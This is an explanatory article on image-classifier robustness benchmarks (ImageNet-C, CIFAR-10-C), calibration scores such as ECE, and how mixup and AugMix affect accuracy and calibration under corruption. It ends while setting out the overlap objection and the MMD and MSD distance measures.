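# Data augmentation, calibration and the overlap objection to image corruption benchmarks

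## What do image corruption benchmarks measure, and how is calibration scored on them?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories and gives each category a probability. Researchers train it on labelled photographs and normally test it on others from the same collection. Cameras in ordinary use take worse pictures, which come out grainy at night, blurred when something moves and washed out in fog. Classifiers make many more mistakes on such images, and they often give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies.

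Researchers measure two things on degraded images: how often the classifier is right, and whether its stated confidence matches that accuracy, which is called calibration. Data augmentation, a popular way to improve both, randomly transforms the training images so that the model trains on more varied images than the dataset contains. Augmentation methods such as mixup and AugMix improve both on the standard test sets of corrupted images. Critics replied that some of the augmentations look much like the test corruptions, so part of the improvement may not extend to other kinds of damage. Judging this objection requires knowing how the test sets were made and what the calibration scores measure.

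### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C work

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with ten categories and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran ImageNet's validation images through 15 corruption algorithms, each at five severities. The resulting 75 corrupted copies make up ImageNet-C. Corrupting the CIFAR-10 test images in the same way gives CIFAR-10-C.

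| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise imitates the effect of low light, and impulse noise imitates bit errors. Algorithms generate all the corruptions, including the weather effects. Fog, for example, is a computer-generated cloud pattern laid over the photograph, and the pattern is different for every image. The mildest corruptions are barely noticeable, and the most severe make the image nearly unreadable. In principle, the correct label never changes, so a picture of a frog should still be labeled "frog" under heavy noise.

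Some corruptions do far more damage than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the harsh ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one type of corruption, let $e_s$ be the classifier's error rate at severity $s$ and $a_s$ AlexNet's. The corruption error is then

$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5}{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5}$$

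The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7, which means that its error rate is on average 76.7% of AlexNet's across the 15 corruptions. On Gaussian noise, its corruption error is 80 and AlexNet gets 88.6% of the images wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% wrong. On brightness, its corruption error is 57 and AlexNet gets 56.5% wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 32% wrong. On CIFAR-10-C, most papers report the average error without dividing by AlexNet's.

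A model can also get a better mCE by being a better classifier overall. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score from the *increase* in error that corruption causes, again relative to AlexNet. On this score, ResNet-50 gets 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Nearly all of the improvement in mCE over those years came with the improvement on clean images.

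### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

Under the benchmark's rule, researchers may train on anything except the ImageNet-C corruptions, and anyone who does train on those should say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it because fitting a model to the test corruptions would lead people to overestimate its robustness. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. The rule still permits training on similar corruptions, such as uniform noise, even though Gaussian noise is in the test.

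The rule was based on evidence that training on one kind of damage often fails to help with another. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a network trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, trained it briefly on blurred ones, and tested it on several kinds of blur. The figures are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

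| Test images | Original network | Sharp + four strengths of defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Later papers usually cite this study for the failures it reports. In the third column of results, for example, a network trained only on strong defocus could no longer recognise sharp photographs. But Vasiljevic and colleagues also stressed "a fair amount of generalization" between blurs, and their results support this. Training on camera shake improved performance on every other blur, while training on defocus improved it on camera shake and slightly reduced it on horizontal motion. They attribute this to defocus removing fine detail in all directions, while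 horizontal motion removes it in only one. So the benefit seems to have carried over where the blurs had similar effects on the image.

The failure was worse with noise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on distorted images sorted into 16 everyday categories, where guessing gives about 6% accuracy. A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

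Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was still only 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. Since training on one corruption can improve accuracy on it but do little for a similar one, a model trained on all 15 corruptions in the benchmark may get an excellent mCE and still fail on a sixteenth.

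*AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites both studies for this reason and excludes contrast, brightness and several other operations from its augmentation method because they overlap with ImageNet-C.

### Confidence, calibration and the scores for them

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top category. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

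$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the usual score puts similar ones together. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $|B_m|$:

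$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with ten predictions and five bins, each 0.2 wide. No prediction falls below 0.4, so the bottom two bins are empty.

| Bin | Right | Wrong | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.79, 0.73, 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
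| 0.4–0.6 | none | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.20. The model is overconfident in the top and bottom bins and slightly underconfident in the middle one, and ECE counts both as errors.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. It is 0.16 with all ten predictions in one bin, because the underconfidence in the middle cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere, and 0.35 with each prediction in its own bin. Ten predictions make an unrealistically small test set, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, list sensitivity to binning and to small test sets as a major limitation of ECE in practice.

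RMS calibration error, which Hendrycks and colleagues use for AugMix, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps weigh more. For the three bins above, it is √(0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 0.26. The two predictions in the lowest bin contribute about three quarters of the sum under the root. Hendrycks and colleagues also put 100 predictions in each bin, whereas Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. An ECE from one paper and an RMS error from another are therefore not directly comparable.

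Neither score measures how accurate the classifier is. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of CIFAR-10's ten categories a probability of 0.1 is right one time in ten, with confidence 0.1, so its ECE is zero. A classifier that is right 90% of the time but always claims 95% confidence has a worse ECE, 0.05.

The Brier score avoids this problem. For each image, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the right category, 0 for the others) across all categories, and then averages these sums over images. It runs from 0 to 2, though some papers divide it by the number of categories, and lower is better. The classifier that ignores its input scores 0.90, and the overconfident one scores about 0.19 if it spreads its remaining 5% evenly. The score falls when a model becomes better calibrated or better at telling one case from another. This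 makes it a fairer overall measure, but a lower score alone does not show which of the two improved.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce ordinary overconfidence. A network computes a raw score for each category, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number $T$ before the softmax is applied. For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the top category a probability of 87%. With $T = 2$ the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the top category gets 67%. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that makes the true labels of some held-out images most probable. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Before scaling, that network was much more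 accurate than an old five-layer network but worse calibrated, as the older network's ECE was only 4.9%.

Temperature scaling also complicates comparisons between models. Slightly lowering an overconfident network's confidence on every image will generally improve its ECE, even though the network is no better at distinguishing hard images from easy ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore treats average confidence as a confounder and removes it with temperature scaling when comparing models.

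### Calibration on corrupted images

Guo and colleagues fitted and tested on images of the same kind. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether models stay calibrated when the test images change, and their study made calibration under corruption a standard test. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They tested both on 16 corruption types, one more than the official 15, at five severities, which gave 80 corrupted test sets. They compared the plain network with temperature scaling and with several methods that average many predictions. These included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass, and an ensemble, which averages ten networks trained from different random starting points. They did not compare augmentation methods. The table gives the median and upper quartile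 of ECE over the corrupted sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, for every method, and good calibration on clean images did not usually predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling still gave better calibration on corrupted images than no scaling. But its ECE was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, and ensembles did clearly better on the hard cases. Size does not seem to explain the ensembles' advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the ordinary ones.

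As images get worse, a network's accuracy typically falls faster than its confidence, and temperature scaling with a $T$ fitted on clean images cannot correct for the difference. Networks do become less confident. In the blur experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues, the average entropy of the original network's predictions (a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities) rose from 1.2 on sharp images to 3.8 under strong defocus. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, one model's ECE under heavy simulated cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling fitted on clean data and 0.403 after.

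Whether calibration gets worse with severity depends on the generation of model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, are *under*confident on clean ImageNet images, and that their ECE falls as the corruption becomes more severe. The paper's explanation is that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can therefore make calibration on corrupted images worse. Temperature scaling, for example, raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity. It seems risky, then, to interpret ECE on its own, because a low value on corrupted images may mean that the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, or only that two errors offset each other.

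Even so, Roschewitz and colleagues note that most studies of calibration under changed conditions rely exclusively on synthetic sets such as ImageNet-C and its CIFAR counterparts. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) still plots ECE against severity on CIFAR-10-C, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE and uses the corruption sets only for testing. However, *LAION-C* (2025) suggests that ImageNet-C may have become too easy for current models.

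Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to evaluate robustness to novel corruptions. Their point of comparison was people, who cope easily with Instagram filters they have never seen. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the space of possible distortions is unlimited. ImageNet-C contains 15 of them, and the list has been public since 2019. Treating a good score as a sign of general robustness means generalizing from those 15 to other corruptions, and how far that inference holds depends partly on the model's training data.

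## How do mixup and AugMix work, and what gains were reported?

Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify*. Mixup and AugMix are two of its best-known forms. Mixup blends two different photographs and blends their labels. AugMix blends several distorted copies of one photograph and keeps the original label.

### Mixup

Ordinary augmentation requires someone to decide which changes leave the label intact. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored handwritten digit may no longer be a digit. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed a method that avoids this decision. It takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ written as lists of probabilities (1 for the right category, 0 for the others), and trains the network on

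$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $x_i$ shows a frog, $x_j$ shows a truck, and $\lambda = 0.7$. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the frog image and 100 in the truck image, its brightness in the blend is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The blend looks like a frog with a faint truck showing through, and its label is 70% frog and 30% truck.

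The blended label discourages extreme confidence. With an ordinary label, the training loss for a frog is $-\ln p(\text{frog})$, which keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1. For the blend, the loss is $-0.7 \ln p(\text{frog}) - 0.3 \ln p(\text{truck})$, which is lowest when the network predicts 70% frog and 30% truck, and rises if the network is more confident than that.

Mixup draws a new $\lambda$ for each blend from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, where $\alpha$ controls how strong the blending is. With $\alpha = 1$, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller values of $\alpha$ make $\lambda$ more likely to be near 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one of the two images has more than 90% of the weight in about two thirds of the blends. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR. On ImageNet,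 they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped and that large values caused underfitting.

On clean images, mixup cut the error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gain was larger with longer training. Mixup cut the error from 23.5% to 23.3% when training lasted 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% when it lasted 200. Blending only images from the same category did not produce these gains, so blending across categories seems to be essential.

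### What mixup did for calibration

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested whether mixup also improves calibration. They trained networks on ImageNet and four smaller image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared mixup with ordinary training and with two methods that discourage high confidence without blending images. Label smoothing moves a small share of each label's probability to the other categories, and the other method penalizes predictions that put too much probability on one category.

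They measured ECE and added a score of their own, the overconfidence error:

$$OE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl[\,conf(B_m) \times \max\bigl(conf(B_m) - acc(B_m),\, 0\bigr)\bigr]$$

This score counts a bin only when confidence exceeds accuracy, and it gives more weight to confident mistakes. For the ten invented predictions in the previous section, the score is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 0.13. The middle bin adds nothing because the model was slightly underconfident there.

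With a well-chosen $\alpha$, mixup improved both accuracy and calibration over ordinary training. These are the results for an 18-layer network:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
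| Label smoothing | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

Changing $\alpha$ affected calibration far more than accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, the setting from the original CIFAR experiments, accuracy hardly changed, but the networks became underconfident, and ECE was about four times as high as with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100. Tuning mixup for accuracy alone could therefore make a model's calibration worse than with ordinary training.

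On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than ordinary training for both networks tested. It was also better calibrated than label smoothing on the larger network, ResNeXt-101, but not on ResNet-50. Its accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than the other methods'. On CIFAR, the calibration benefit lasted, with no upward trend in ECE even after 1,000 passes through the data.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested one network on unfamiliar images, though they did not use ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. They trained the network on STL-10, which has ten categories, and then showed it ImageNet photographs from other categories and images of random noise. A useful confidence score should be lower on these than on ordinary test images. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance.

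| Method | Unfamiliar categories | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout | 78.9% | 70.6% |

Mixup's advantage was small on photographs but large on noise. Temperature scaling's poor result is surprising, because dividing all the scores by one number would normally change the ranking of images by confidence only a little.

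Their closest test to image corruption added increasingly strong random noise to the STL-10 test images. The mixup network lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one, and its confidence fell at a similar pace to its accuracy. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images became less like the training data. This suggests that mixup can help calibration on damaged images, but the evidence comes from one network, one dataset and one kind of damage.

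More recent results on specialized images are mixed. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (2026), mixup nearly halved one skin-cancer classifier's ECE, from 0.0500 to 0.0254, but barely changed a second classifier's, from 0.0207 to 0.0198. Both became slightly worse at telling melanoma from other cases. RandAugment and TrivialAugment, which don't change the labels, lowered ECE more than mixup did for both classifiers. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing people by their veins, found that classifiers trained with any of the mixup-based methods were worse calibrated than the plain classifier.

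### How AugMix builds a training image

AugMix takes its operations from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which searches automatically for the mix of image operations that gives the best validation accuracy. Of AutoAugment's 16 operations, the ones that Hendrycks and colleagues left out for overlapping with ImageNet-C were contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image). They also used no operation that adds noise or blur.

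*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) lists nine operations in AugMix. Five are geometric: rotation, horizontal and vertical shifting, and horizontal and vertical slanting. The other four alter the image's tones. Autocontrast stretches them to the full range, equalize evens out their distribution, posterize reduces the number of distinct levels, and solarize inverts the bright pixels.

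From a training image $x_{orig}$, AugMix makes a new one in four steps:

1. It picks three operations at random, with random strengths where the operation has one, and applies the first, the first two or all three. Each length is equally likely. The result is called a chain.
2. It does this three times, starting from the original image each time.
3. It averages the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$. These come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that sum to one. At the default setting of 1, every such combination is equally likely.
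4. It blends this average with the original image, using a weight $m$ from a Beta distribution. With the default setting, $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

In one formula,

$$x_{augmix} = m\,x_{orig} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{orig})$$

If a pixel has brightness 100 in the original and 120, 80 and 200 after the three chains, then weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 124. If $m$ is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 124 = 114.4.

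Long chains of operations add variety, but they can distort a picture until it no longer resembles a real one. AugMix reduces this problem by blending the chains' outputs with the original image. On average, the original contributes half of the final image and each chain a sixth, so one badly distorted output usually does limited harm.

Removing operations by name does not guarantee that the remaining ones look different from the test corruptions. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, had already removed contrast from AutoAugment for the same reason, but called this imperfect because other operations might still be correlated with the corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, noted that posterizing, one of AugMix's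 operations, produces images that look similar to JPEG-compressed ones.

### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes the training loss. For every training image, it makes two augmented versions and passes all three images through the network. This gives three lists of category probabilities, $p_{orig}$, $p_{aug1}$ and $p_{aug2}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{orig}, y) + \gamma\, JS(p_{orig};\, p_{aug1};\, p_{aug2})$$

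The first term is the usual classification loss, and it uses only the original image. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and $\gamma$ is a fixed weight. To calculate it, let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the three predictions. Then

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(KL[p_{orig}\,\|\,\bar{p}] + KL[p_{aug1}\,\|\,\bar{p}] + KL[p_{aug2}\,\|\,\bar{p}]\bigr)$$

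where $KL[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$ measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. If all three predictions agree, the divergence is zero. Suppose instead that there are only two categories and the network gives the right one 90% on the original, 60% on the first augmented version and 30% on the second. The average is 60%, the three KL terms are about 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is about 0.137.

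The label affects the predictions for the augmented images only indirectly. The classification loss pulls the prediction for the original towards the right answer, and the divergence pulls the three predictions together. A network that was confident on the original and unsure about the augmented images could reduce the divergence by becoming more confident on the augmented images or less confident on the original, so the formula alone does not show whether confidence will rise or fall.

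### Results on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with each of seven methods. The table gives averages over the four networks. The clean error column uses the ordinary test images, and the other two columns use CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Clean error | Error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
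| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 5.0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% |

CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network. All the methods, including "standard" training, use random flipping and cropping.

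AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted images and cut the calibration error by almost two thirds, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. It also reduced the average error on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3% without new tuning. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for CIFAR-10-C, 28.4% and 12.4%, which are sometimes quoted instead of the averages above.

Mixup cut classification error by about a fifth and halved calibration error, even though its calibration on clean images was worse than that of standard training. The gap was wider for adversarial training, which cut classification error by 6% and calibration error by 48%. CutMix improved calibration but made slightly more mistakes. These methods evidently changed the networks' confidence by more than the change in accuracy would require.

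Calibration error also varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. With standard training, the RMS calibration error was 16.4% for ResNeXt and 27.6% for WideResNet, although their classification error rates were similar (27.5% and 26.9%). With AugMix, the RMS calibration error ranged from 5.2% to 11.7% across the four networks. AugMix had the lowest calibration error on every network, so its ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

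AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. With AugMix, the RMS calibration error stayed roughly level as corruptions became more severe, even though accuracy fell. The calibration error of ensembles was similarly steady.

The size of the ImageNet-C gain depends on the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, and Lopes and colleagues reported 75.3%, both with about the same clean error. Against those baselines, AugMix's 68.4% is an improvement of 7 or 8 points instead of 12. That is still substantial, but differences in training and evaluation affect comparisons between papers.

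AugMix reduced the error on all 15 corruptions. The largest drops were on contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately removed the contrast operation and never used blur. AugMix may generalize well to new corruptions, or the remaining operations may produce similar images anyway. Autocontrast and equalize also change contrast, and several shifted copies of a picture, overlaid, can look like motion blur.

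### Which parts of AugMix made the difference

To separate the parts of AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues trained WideResNet with different combinations of them and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% |
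| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Most of the gain on this benchmark came from training the network on many random chains of ordinary image operations, which alone lowered the error by 9.9 points, nearly two thirds of the total reduction. Blending several chains lowered it by 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss lowered it by 2.3 points without blending and 1.9 with blending. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

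On ImageNet-C, random chains of the same operations lowered mCE only from 80.6% to 76.1%, about a third of AugMix's gain. They also did worse than AutoAugment's learned combinations, which reached 72.7%, though they had done clearly better on CIFAR-10-C. Blending and the consistency loss therefore seem to matter more on ImageNet's larger images, but other differences between the experiments could contribute.

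This breakdown covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the calibration gain came mainly from the random operations, the blending or the consistency loss.

### Other augmentations

Four more methods come up often in tests of corruption robustness:

- **Patch Gaussian**, from Lopes and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image. It is a compromise between adding noise everywhere, which tends to hurt clean accuracy, and blanking out a square, which tends not to help robustness.
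- **Stylized-ImageNet**, from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repaints each training photograph in the style of a random painting, so that the network has to rely on shapes instead of textures.
- **Adversarial noise training (ANT)**, from Rusak and colleagues, trains a second network to generate the noise that most confuses the classifier, while the classifier learns to resist it. In one version the noise at each pixel is independent, and in another it can form small patterns across neighboring pixels.
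- **DeepAugment**, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes each image through a network built to reproduce or sharpen images, and randomly distorts that network's weights and internal signals on the way.

Rusak and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet-C, all with ResNet-50. They reported plain accuracy (higher is better) with and without the three noise corruptions.

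| Training | All 15 corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, independent pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT, patterned noise | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| ANT, patterned noise, with Stylized-ImageNet | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with plain Gaussian noise gave a better overall score than AugMix, but Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Without the noise corruptions, AugMix was 3.3 points ahead. Both versions of ANT, used alone, also beat AugMix overall but fell behind it when the noise corruptions were excluded.

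Training with Gaussian noise still raised accuracy on the 12 other corruptions by 4.8 points. This seems to conflict with earlier experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, where training on one type of noise did not help even with another type. Rusak and colleagues point out that those experiments used much stronger distortions. In their own tests, the strength of the noise was crucial, and they always kept half of each training batch clean. So whether training on one corruption helps with others depends partly on how strong the corruption is and how much clean data is used alongside it.

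## What is the overlap objection, and how can overlap be measured?

Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur and contrast out of AugMix so that it would share no operations with the ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that this precaution is too weak because two different operations can produce very similar images.

In a small initial experiment, they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each using a single type of image operation for augmentation. As in AugMix, they overlaid several randomly altered copies of each picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. The networks trained with geometric operations did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with color operations did no better. The likely reason is that overlaying shifted copies of a picture has much the same effect as a moving camera, which records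 the scene at a series of slightly different positions. This in effect blurred the training images, although none of the operations was a blur.

### The argument

The objection generalizes from this case:

1. The benchmark's rule, and the exclusion lists of methods such as AugMix, mainly keep out operations that are the same as a test corruption.
2. Training on an operation that merely resembles a corruption also lowers the error on that corruption.
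3. The augmentations that do well on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C include operations that resemble the corruptions.
4. So part of their gain probably comes from this resemblance, and that part need not appear on corruptions that look different.

This conclusion is fairly modest, since augmentation could still help with unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues find it encouraging that training on a simple operation can help with a more complicated corruption that resembles it. Their complaint is about evaluation, where they want researchers to treat similar augmentations and corruptions "with the same care as identical transforms".

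The resemblance between shifted copies and motion blur is easy to see, but checking the overlap objection across a whole benchmark requires measuring how closely the augmentations resemble the corruptions.

### Measuring the distance between operations

Mintun and colleagues compare what the operations do to the internal features of a trained network. Comparing images pixel by pixel would not work, because two samples of heavy noise look alike to people but differ at almost every pixel. They train the network with only the default augmentation, so that it has no special exposure to the operations under study. The features are the values in its last hidden layer, from which the network computes its category scores.

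Call these values $\hat{f}(x)$ for an image $x$. An operation $t$ turns the image into $t(x)$ and so changes the values. Averaging the change over a fixed sample of images $\mathbb{D}_S$ gives a description of the operation itself:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathbb{D}_S}\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

If a blur changes two features by (2, −1) on one photograph and by (4, −3) on another, its description is the average, (3, −2). The distance between two operations is the straight-line distance between their descriptions.

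An augmentation scheme such as AugMix is a distribution of operations, because it draws a new one for every image. A corruption such as impulse noise also varies from image to image. An obvious way to compare two distributions is to measure the distance between their averages. Mintun and colleagues call this MMD, short for maximal mean discrepancy:

$$d_{MMD} = \|\mu_a - \mu_c\|$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average description of the scheme's augmentations, and $\mu_c$ is the average description of the corruption's variants. To show why this measure fails, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training images gets noise and the rest get blur. The average of the mixture then lies on the straight line between the noise average $\mu_{noise}$ and the blur average $\mu_{blur}$, so

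$$d_{MMD} = (1-q)\,\|\mu_{blur} - \mu_{noise}\|$$

With 5% noise in the mixture, the distance is 95% of what it would be with none. But the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise. The network evidently needed only a few noisy images to learn to handle noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because networks are good at memorizing rare examples.

They therefore use the minimal sample distance, or MSD. This is the distance from the average of the corruption to the *closest* member of a large set $\mathbb{A}$ of sampled augmentations:

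$$d_{MSD} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \|f(a) - \mu_c\|$$

In the main experiment, $\mathbb{A}$ contains 100,000 augmentations. Even if only one in 10,000 were impulse noise, $\mathbb{A}$ would include about ten of them, so the MSD to impulse noise would be small.

Here is an invented example with two features and a corruption whose average is (4, 0).

| Scheme | Sampled augmentations | Average | MMD | MSD |
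|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (2, 1), (2, 0), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Broad | (4, 1), (−4, 1), (0, −5) | (0, −1) | 4.1 | 1.0 |

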